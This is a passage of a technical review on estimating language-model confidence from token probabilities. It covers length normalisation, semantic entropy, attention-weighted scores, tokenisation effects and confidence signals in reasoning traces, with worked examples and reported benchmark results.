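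The same effect can rank a less probable answer first. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the label "Business & Finance", in which "Finance" may be nearly certain once the model has written "Business &". Suppose a model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.60 and "Business" 0.30, and the two tokens after "Business" have 0.99 each. The joint probabilities are 0.60 and 0.29, but the normalised ones are 0.60 and 0.66, so the less probable label ranks first. *LBR* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems that recommend products by generating their titles. Normalisation shifted the recommendations towards products with longer titles and sometimes reduced accuracy, because it treats every token as equally informative.

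Normalisation also means that the score can no longer be read as a probability. The two normalised scores in the table add up to 1.63, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes the same problem with its own method, which uses the probabilities of several sampled responses. The problem did little harm in its experiments. Normalising changed the results only slightly on short answers to questions about images, and on long responses the normalised version did better than every other method tested.

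Aichberger and colleagues reject normalisation, partly on theoretical grounds. Their derivation from the zero-one score justifies using the probability of the most probable response, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is a different quantity. They also argue that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens, which carry most of the information about uncertainty. In the example with the labels, one token at 0.30 brought the normalised score of a three-token label down to 0.66. If the same token appears in a response of 20 tokens and all the others have 0.99, the normalised score is 0.93. With 100 tokens it is 0.98. In a sum of logprobs, the improbable token lowers the score by the same amount at any length.

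Their experiments on question answering support the objection. The joint probability had a higher AUROC than its normalised version in all 18 combinations of model, response style and correctness function. The gap was small for short phrases, where the averages were 0.72 and 0.71 when a language model judged correctness, and larger for full sentences, where they were 0.62 and 0.55.

### The least probable token

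The minimum token probability scores a response by its least probable token, so predictable tokens don't dilute the effect of a doubtful one. CVS Health's documentation page *Minimum Token Probability* recommends it for finding responses where the model's predictions are confident overall but uncertain about a specific part. The 100-token response above would score 0.30, the probability of its doubtful token.

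The drawback is that the score cannot distinguish one improbable token from ten. It also still depends on length, because a longer response has more chances to contain an improbable token. If one token in a hundred has a probability below 0.5, at random, about 10% of ten-token responses contain such a token, but 63% of 100-token responses do. In the Canberra example, both minima come from the first token, which determines whether the response is a bare name or a full sentence. The minimum there reflects uncertainty about the wording, and there may be no uncertainty about the capital.

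### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues remove the effect of length by regression instead of division. They collect responses from one model on one task and compute an uncertainty score u for each, such as the negative logarithm of the joint probability. Then they fit a straight line that predicts u from the number of tokens |y|. The corrected score is the difference between the actual and the predicted value:

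$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta)$$

Suppose the fitted line for questions like the one about Australia starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.08 per token. "Canberra" has three tokens and an uncertainty of 0.81, where the line predicts 0.74. The full sentence has nine tokens and an uncertainty of 1.28, where the line predicts 1.22. Subtracting the predictions gives corrected scores of 0.07 and 0.06, which are almost equal.

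This step needs no labelled answers. For summaries and mathematics, where quality changes with length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length and subtract that prediction too. Longer mathematical solutions are less often correct, so the second subtraction raises their uncertainty scores again.

In all 24 combinations of three models and eight sets of translations into English, uncertainty rose with length when measured by joint probability and fell with length when measured by perplexity, although two of the perplexity trends were not significant. Perplexity's division by length had therefore overcorrected. On XSum, the downward trend with perplexity was even steeper than the upward trend with joint probability.

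The correction was tested by discarding the most uncertain responses step by step and tracking the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio summarises the result, with 0 for discarding in random order and 1 for discarding in perfect order. The table shows the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B. The translation figures are averages over the eight sets, with quality rated by an automatic metric called Comet.

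| Task | Joint probability | Joint probability, corrected | Perplexity | Perplexity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Averaged over all models, the correction raised the ratio of the joint probability by 0.09 on translation and 0.03 on summaries, but did not change it on mathematics. It raised the ratio of perplexity by 0.05 on translation, 0.01 on summaries and 0.09 on mathematics. The mathematics results fit the idea that longer responses sometimes deserve lower scores. Accuracy and joint probability both fell with length on that task, so the joint probability needed little correction. Perplexity instead indicated greater certainty for longer solutions.

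A corrected score shows only whether a response is more or less uncertain than is usual for its length, so it is not a probability. Calculating it requires a sample of other responses to the same kind of task. The user also has to know whether quality depends on length in that task, and needs labelled examples if it does. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a straight-line fit may be too simple for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, although curved fits were not consistently better on translation.

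The size of the improvement also depended on who or what rated the translations. On the same responses, the joint probability gained 0.18 when the metric was MetricX, compared with 0.09 for Comet. Such metrics can have length biases of their own. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found one in metrics that rate a translation without a reference, and larger models did not remove it.

### When the correctness function also favours short responses

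A length bias in the correctness function can make a confidence score look better than it is. ROUGE-L F1, a common correctness function, finds the longest series of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the response, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Canberra", the short response scores 1. The six-word sentence has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so it scores 0.29. Several papers, including *LM-Polygraph*, use a threshold of 0.5, which would count the sentence as incorrect.

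Suppose a short and a long response are correct, with joint probabilities of 0.45 and 0.28, and another short and long response are wrong, with joint probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25. The correct response has the higher score in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the correctness function marks the long correct response as wrong, only the response at 0.45 counts as correct. It scores higher than the other three, so the AUROC rises to 1 even though the scores are unchanged.

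Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed this problem mathematically and compared it with random errors, which do less damage. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of "correct" labels that are right, and b the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

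$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a + b - 1)$$

When a and b are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65 become 0.70 and 0.62. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher AUROC. Errors that depend on length can reverse this order, because they raise the AUROC of some scores and lower that of others.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Four models of about 7 billion parameters answered each question in one brief but complete sentence. The researchers calculated the AUROC of eight uncertainty scores with seven correctness functions, and found that the ranking of the scores depended on which function they used. The table shows how each score, read as confidence, correlates with the number of tokens in the response. A correlation of −1 would mean that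 longer responses always score lower.

| Score | What it uses | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | Product of the token probabilities | −0.9 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | Classifier on the model's internal state | −0.7 |
| Naive entropy | Joint probabilities of several sampled responses | −0.4 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | Sampled responses grouped by meaning | −0.3 |
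| Probe trained on a judge's labels | Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | Sampled responses grouped by meaning | 0.1 |
| Mean token entropy | Average spread of the distribution at each step | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | Average of the logprobs | 0.3 |

The bias spreads through training labels. The two probes differ only in these labels, and the one trained on ROUGE-L labels became strongly biased toward short responses.

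Most of the correctness functions also gave longer responses lower scores. Those based on shared words or on the similarity of embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, had correlations with length between −0.4 and −0.7. Three functions had correlations between −0.1 and 0. They were ROUGE-L recall, which ignores the length of the response, and two that use a language model as a judge, AlignScore (a small model trained to compare texts) and Qwen2.5-72B with a suitable prompt.

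As a control, Santilli and colleagues also used response length as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with the real scores under the functions based on words and embeddings, but came last under the judges. They suspect the same bias explains why joint probability ranked so high in the *LM-Polygraph* tests. An earlier paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, had already traced the conflicting conclusions of two other studies to this bias.

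The researchers had four people check each of 450 responses to find out which correctness functions to trust. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between pairs of people was 0.83 to 0.86. The prompted judge agreed with them almost as well, at 0.80 to 0.85, and AlignScore reached 0.82 to 0.87. ROUGE-L recall came next, at 0.71 to 0.75. ROUGE-L F1 with the usual threshold of 0.5 scored 0, probably because it gave nearly all the full-sentence responses the same label.

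Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking it against human labels for the task. ROUGE-L recall needs less computation, but a response can pass it by listing several answers, one of which is correct. The judge's errors may again correlate with the confidence score if the same model both judges the responses and supplies the score.

Aichberger and colleagues used a language model to judge full sentences, so a preference for short responses probably doesn't explain why the joint probability beat its normalised version on them. But the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, was also one of the models they tested.

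Length is the easiest shared bias to measure, but there may be others. For example, rare words can lower a response's joint probability and also make the response less likely to match the wording of the reference answer, which would inflate the AUROC in the same way.

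## One answer, many wordings

Joint probability measures how likely the model is to produce one exact string, but most answers can be worded in many ways, and the model divides its probability among them. A user who sees only the response "Canberra" and its score of 0.446 might think that the model would name another city more than half the time, although the wordings that name Canberra have a total probability of at least 0.724.

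### The probability of a meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the joint probabilities of all strings that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

Here c is the set of strings that mean the same thing when given as responses to the prompt x. The prompt matters because "Canberra" is not a claim by itself, but as an answer to the question it means the same thing as the full sentence.

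Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because the set includes "Canberra.", "It's Canberra", "That would be Canberra" and countless longer variants. Each listed string raises a lower bound on the sum. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for the probability outside the listed answers. For the question about Australia this is 0.276, so the probability of Canberra as an answer is between 0.724 and 1.

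Sampling can estimate the total probability of all responses that name Canberra, as in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues. The share of sampled responses that name Canberra approaches this total as the sample grows. Kuhn and colleagues consider the full probability of a correct free-form answer intractable, so they prefer AUROC to measures of calibration.

### Competition between surface forms

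The problem became widely known through multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studied the common practice of choosing the option to which a model gives the highest probability. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is right but not listed, and so little to "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" gets a higher probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option was written "U.S. of A."

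Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of each option by its probability after a short prompt that indicates only the type of task:

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

This correction is another form of the log-probability subtraction in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, but it uses a task-specific phrase such as "because" instead of an empty prompt. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the commonsense questions of CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, where the right answers are often stock phrases that are probable even without the question.

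To test whether competition explains the gains, the researchers reversed questions about cause and effect. They scored "the bar closed" after each of two causes, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", instead of scoring the causes after "The bar closed because". The scored text is then the same for both options, so other wordings can't lower the score of only one of them. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the option's logprob from about −16 to about −20 in the original format, but left the score at about −12 in the reversed one.

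The accuracy figures are less convincing than this example. Reversal improved the plain probability's accuracy at only four of eight model sizes, and it fell from 85.2% to 83.6% with the largest model. Some reversed sentences sound less natural, which may hide part of the benefit.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between wordings cannot change the choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. All other strings share the remaining 0.10, so even if every one of them were a synonym of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

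Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. With two worked examples added, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions. But accuracy did not always improve. Two models without that training, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, did best with the prompt that put the least probability on the listed options.

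Having many wordings for one answer distorts a confidence score more easily than a choice among options. "Whirlpool bath" is still the top choice in the example, but if the missing 0.10 belongs to "bathtub", the score of 0.55 understates the model's confidence in the idea by that amount. Free-form questions also have no list of options to put in the prompt.

### Grouping sampled responses by meaning

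Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, approximates the sum over wordings with a sample. The model writes several responses to one prompt, usually about ten. A second model then compares them in the context of the question and puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups, so it is low when one meaning has nearly all the probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it as

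$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{y \in C_i} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{y \in C_j} p(y \mid x)}$$

where each Cᵢ is a group of sampled responses. The division makes the group probabilities sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues need it because they use length-normalised probabilities, which can add up to more than 1, as the two responses about Canberra showed. The formula also weights each group by its probability. Kuhn and colleagues had instead averaged −log P over the groups with equal weights. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that average is 1.20, although the entropy is only 0.33.

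The table applies the formula to the Canberra example, using plain joint probabilities.

| Sampled responses | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (0.446) and the full sentence (0.278) | 0.67 | 0 |
| The same two and "Sydney" (0.05) | 0.86 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the model splits all its probability between two wordings of the same answer, so grouping them by meaning reduces the entropy to zero. "Sydney" is a different answer, so it raises the entropy over meanings as well as over wordings.

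Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy over strings. The models had to answer in a complete sentence, which can be worded in many ways, and this favours a method that ignores differences in wording.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage. Some errors come from the definition of equivalence. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and reported uncertainty even though the model was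 consistent. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the sum of probabilities but replaces the entailment test with distances between embeddings.

Semantic entropy also gives one score per prompt rather than a separate score for each response. In the second row of the table, it is 0.24 whether the user receives "Canberra" or "Sydney". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a successor, Semantic Density, that scores the greedy response by how close in meaning the sampled responses are to it, weighted by their probabilities. Another variant of semantic entropy counts the responses in each group and needs no probabilities.

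### Reweighting the tokens of one response

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. A method that uses less compute generates a single response and gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. For example, if the question is which planet is known as the Red Planet and the response is "Mars is known as the Red Planet", only "Mars" answers the question.

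Bakman and colleagues build this into MARS, short for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring:

$$\text{MARS}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2n} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

The importance values u sum to 1 over the response. MARS is halfway between the length-normalised probability and a score based on importance alone, and it equals the length-normalised probability when all the importance values are equal.

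To find the importance of a phrase, Bakman and colleagues mask it and use a model trained to compare answers to score how well the rest matches the original response. They give the phrase more weight if the match is worse, and divide that weight equally among its tokens. Since this takes one pass per phrase, they trained a small model with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importance in a single pass. It adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

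Across three sets of questions and five models, MARS raised the AUROC of the length-normalised probability by 0.028 on average and 0.058 at most. On medical questions, whose answers often need several sentences, the gain was only 0.005. Bakman and colleagues did not compare MARS with the plain joint probability, so its gain over that score is unknown.

In one variation, they gave each phrase's weight to its most probable token alone, and the gain disappeared. The AUROC for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA was 0.699, compared with 0.702 without MARS. The most probable token is often the predictable end of a name, such as "speare" after "Shake" or "berra" after "Can". Giving the weight to the least probable token worked as well as sharing it equally among the phrase's tokens.

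Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, take the weights from the language model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They show the model its own response together with the question and ask whether the response is correct. They ignore the verdict and record how much attention the last token of this prompt pays to each token of the response. If a is this attention, the score is

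$$C(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}$$

A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads (Mistral 7B has 1,024), and many of them probably track things like grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate the score with each head separately on 1,000 questions with known answers, then average the attention of the ten heads with the highest AUROC. So the method requires labelled questions as well as access to the model's attention.

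Unlike Bakman and colleagues, they compared their score with the plain product, and they also used it inside semantic entropy. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.886 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.882 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Contextualized Sequence Likelihood | 0.901 | 0.728 | 0.761 |
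| Semantic entropy, joint probabilities | 0.897 | 0.723 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.902 | 0.747 | 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy, attention-weighted | 0.908 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Attention weights raised the AUROC of the joint probability by 0.015 on TriviaQA, 0.030 on CoQA and 0.068 on Natural Questions. Grouping by meaning with plain joint probabilities gained 0.011 to 0.026. These gains are all smaller than the gap of about 0.10 that Farquhar and colleagues found between entropy over meanings and entropy over strings. The length-normalised score beat the joint probability on two of the three datasets, whereas Aichberger and colleagues had found the joint probability ahead in every comparison. Which of the two scores does better therefore seems to depend on the experiment.

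Part of the gain from attention depends on having suitable labelled questions for selecting the attention heads. The average AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.761 when the heads were selected on Natural Questions and 0.736 when they were selected on CoQA.

Reweighting cannot solve the problem in the Canberra example. If all the importance goes to the two tokens of "Canberra", MARS gives 0.73 for the short response and 0.91 for the full sentence. If the attention goes to the same two tokens, Contextualized Sequence Likelihood gives 0.70 and 0.95 after conversion from logarithms. Both gaps are wider than the one between the length-normalised scores, 0.76 and 0.87.

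The gap widens because, in the short response, the model's uncertainty about wording lowers the probability of "Can", the token that names the city. Weighting the tokens in one response can't recover the probability that the model assigned to other responses. Grouping responses recovers it but still counts unimportant tokens when calculating each string's probability, which may be why combining the two methods did best.

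### Tasks with many valid outputs

A question about a capital has one right answer that can be worded in many ways, whereas translation and summarisation tasks have many good outputs, which can differ in meaning as well as wording. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) argue in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* that a confident model should spread its probability over several good outputs in such tasks, so a low probability for the top output need not indicate doubt.

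Two confidence scores use the joint probabilities of 100 candidates generated with beam search. One is the ratio of the highest probability to the k-th highest, with k tuned for each task. The other, called tail thinness, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and adds up their squares. It is 1 if a single candidate has all the probability, 0.25 if four share it equally, and 0.01 if all 100 do. A model that splits its probability equally among four good translations therefore scores far higher than one with no preference among the 100 candidates.

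Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BART and Flan-T5, and measured how strongly each score correlated with the quality of the top output. They did not test the plain product of the token probabilities. The table compares tail thinness with the average token probability.

| Task | BART, average token probability | BART, tail thinness | Flan-T5, average token probability | Flan-T5, tail thinness |
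|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Filipino–English | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Translation, German–English | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Translation, Russian–English | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Summaries, CNN/DailyMail | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Summaries, XSum | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On all three translation sets, the shape of the distribution was much more informative than the top output for BART. For Flan-T5, it helped on only one of them, and on news summaries both scores were weak. The published correlations are absolute values, so they don't show whether a higher score went with better or worse outputs. Neither new score depends on what the outputs mean, so four good translations and four different mistranslations with the same probabilities would get the same confidence score.

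Grouping by meaning is difficult with long texts, because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and not on others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and calculated the entropy of new answers to those questions. They had to use the count-based version because GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time.

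### One text, several tokenisations

Even a single text can correspond to several token sequences. Llama 2's tokeniser splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model also gives some probability to "Tok", "en" and "s", which spell the same word. The full probability of a text is the sum over all such sequences. The usual calculation includes only the tokeniser's standard sequence, so its result can only be too low. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all texts, calculated this way, can sum to less than 1.

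This sum is also impractical to compute for all but short texts. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that the Llama 2 vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract into tokens. They prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to estimate how much probability is missed by scoring only one tokenisation of a text. They drew 30 tokenisations of each text at random, divided the joint probability of each by the probability of drawing it, and averaged the results. For GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, including the other tokenisations usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%. The gain was 1% to 2% for some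 tweets, transcribed speech and languages with little training data, such as Basque.

A 0.5% improvement in log-probability would raise the joint probability of "Canberra" from 0.446 to 0.448, and a 2% improvement would raise it to 0.453. Counting the full-sentence wording as well raises the probability of the answer by 0.278, so for short answers the choice of words matters far more than the choice of tokens. The small error accumulates in a long text. For the 1,000-token response with a logprob sum of −105.4, a 0.5% improvement multiplies the joint probability by 1.7.

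In rare cases, the standard tokenisation of a string has almost none of the string's probability. Geh and colleagues found that the standard tokenisation of "Hypnopaturist" had only 0.04%, while a different one had 99.48%. They also found that models wrote more non-standard sequences as their output grew longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English. A program that saves only the text of a response and tokenises it again may therefore score a different sequence from the one the model wrote, which it can avoid by saving the original tokens.

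## Responses that follow a chain of reasoning or a series of actions

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, while the answer may be a single number. The model divides its probability for an answer among all the traces that could lead to it, as well as among different wordings of the answer.

### Three probabilities for one answer

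Let x be the prompt, r the trace and a the answer. The whole-response probability is the joint probability of the trace and the answer:

$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The conditional answer probability multiplies only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and treats the trace as given:

$$p(a \mid x, r) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

The total answer probability is a sum over every trace the model could have written:

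$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. Traces that arrive at 408, the right result, have a total probability of 0.70. Traces that slip in the last addition and arrive at 398 have 0.20. Whichever result the trace reaches, the model repeats it as the answer with probability 0.99. The table compares one trace of each kind, both 200 tokens long with a geometric mean token probability of 0.97. (These figures are invented.)

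| Probability | Answer 408 (right) | Answer 398 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Answer given the trace | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Answer summed over traces | 0.69 | 0.20 |

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of an answer, summed over all possible reasoning traces, as the proper definition of confidence in that answer. Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different traces of 100 tokens. Sampling agreement estimates it by generating the whole response several times and counting how often the same answer appears.

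The same researchers tested all three on nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BBH). The last row of the table shows their own method, which approximates the sum from a single response.

| Score | GSM8K, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | MATH, AUROC | MATH, ECE | BBH, AUROC | BBH, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
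| Whole-response probability | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.453 |
| Conditional answer probability | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 | 0.661 | 0.381 |
| Sampling agreement, five answers | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 | 0.795 | 0.316 |
| Attention chain | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.242 |

The ECE figures need careful interpretation because the researchers balanced each test set so that half the responses were correct. On such a set, a score that is always near 0 or always near 1 has an ECE of about 0.5. The whole-response probability is usually close to 0 and the conditional answer probability close to 1, so they have similar ECEs even though the first is underconfident and the second is overconfident.

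### Length as a signal

The whole-response probability depends mostly on the length of the trace. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,066 tokens per problem with its reasoning mode on and 1,674 with it off. Because each extra token shrinks the joint probability, a trace twice as long as another scores higher only if its average logprob is less than half as far below zero.

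Length still helps to rank responses, because wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark, although the two sets of lengths overlapped substantially. This explains how the whole-response probability can have a high AUROC on mathematics even though its values are useless as probabilities. Its advantage shrank where right and wrong responses had similar lengths, as they did for most models on BBH.

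The number of tokens in a reasoning trace can also serve as a confidence score, without using their probabilities. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that trace length performs about as well as verbalised confidence. The effect remained after they adjusted for problem difficulty and for a length bias that a common training method introduces. They attribute the effect to reasoning training, which they think changes how trace length relates to accuracy.

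Althoubi's results suggest that the usefulness of length depends on the format of the answer rather than on reasoning training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with open-ended answers, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four models that reasoned and 0.878 for four that did not. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 across all the open-ended mathematics sets, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues had tested knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where length varies less.

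Trace length also transfers poorly across benchmarks. For every model Althoubi tested, its AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) likewise calls trace length inconsistent across models, and proposes comparing the doubt expressed in a trace with the explicit self-checks in it. However, expressions of doubt can simply reflect the trace's length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave Althoubi an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 0.474 after a correction for length.

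Averaging over tokens removes the direct penalty for length, but a few uncertain steps then have little effect on the score of a long trace. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, found that average confidence over a trace separates correct from incorrect traces on contest problems, but warn that it can hide critical errors in the middle of a trace. One alternative is to describe how uncertainty changes along the trace, for example by its slope. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.807 with this approach.

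### When the trace has already settled the answer

Once a trace contains the incorrect line "340 + 68 = 398", the model only has to copy 398 as its final answer. The conditional answer probability is therefore equally high after a mistake and after correct working. Althoubi cites a measurement by Utkarsh Bahuguna on multiple-choice science questions. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the answer had a median margin of 20.52 in natural-log units (a probability ratio of about 800 million), which was as large as the margin in samples that agreed.

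Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training and size, so comparing two models can't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. Qwen3 avoids this problem because a setting in the prompt turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8B and 32B versions in both modes, along with four other models. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 responses.

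Althoubi fitted a linear selector on MATH-500 that predicts whether a response is correct from six inputs: a classifier on the model's internal state, the entropy at the answer tokens, the average logprob of the answer, trace length, agreement among the eight samples, and the number of hedging words. The table shows the weight on the answer logprob.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
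| Qwen3-8B | −0.176 | +0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.379 | −0.080 |

At 8B, given the other five signals, a more confident answer counts in favour of correctness with reasoning off (a positive weight) and against it with reasoning on (a negative weight). At 32B, the weight is negative in both modes, but much closer to zero with reasoning off. The weights were also negative for the two Olmo models, which always reason, and positive for the two Gemma models, which don't. Althoubi's explanation is that the logprob at the answer measures how firmly the trace has committed to a result, and that firm commitment is a bad sign among wrong answers.

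These weights are weaker evidence than they look. A weight in a combined selector shows what a signal adds to the other five, so the logprob weight can be negative even if higher logprobs on their own go with correct answers. This may have happened here, because agreement among samples had by far the largest weight in both modes and may already contain much of the same information. The weights are also point estimates from one fit per model, with no confidence intervals. A related signal tested alone, the entropy at the answer tokens, showed no reversal for Qwen3-8B. Its average AUROC over the five benchmarks was weak in both modes, at 0.542 with reasoning on and 0.580 with reasoning off.

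Althoubi ran a more practical test of whether confidence scores improve the answer a user receives. Plain majority voting takes the most common of the eight answers, while weighted voting counts each answer in proportion to its confidence score. Althoubi compared seven weighted methods with the plain vote on every model and benchmark, and none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Before the correction, five reached the 0.05 significance threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence responses before the vote.

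### Wrong answers that many traces share

The total answer probability avoids the copying problem, but a wrong answer can still have a high total if many traces lead to it. Althoubi measured how often wrong answers agree by drawing two wrong answers to the same problem and checking whether they were identical. Reasoning made errors less frequent but more likely to match. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probability of a match was 0.509 with reasoning on and 0.379 with reasoning off. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark.

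Agreement was a slightly worse confidence score with reasoning on. At 8B, turning reasoning on lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' expectation that calibration suffers when a model reasons first, although AUROC measures ranking, not calibration.

### Scoring the tokens that lead to the answer

UQAC, an attention-chain method by Li, Qiang and colleagues, tries to approximate the total answer probability without repeated sampling. It selects up to three tokens in the trace that received the most attention when the model wrote the answer. It then repeats this step for the selected tokens, working back towards the prompt. A filter keeps the tokens whose output logits are most similar to the answer's, up to a maximum of ten.

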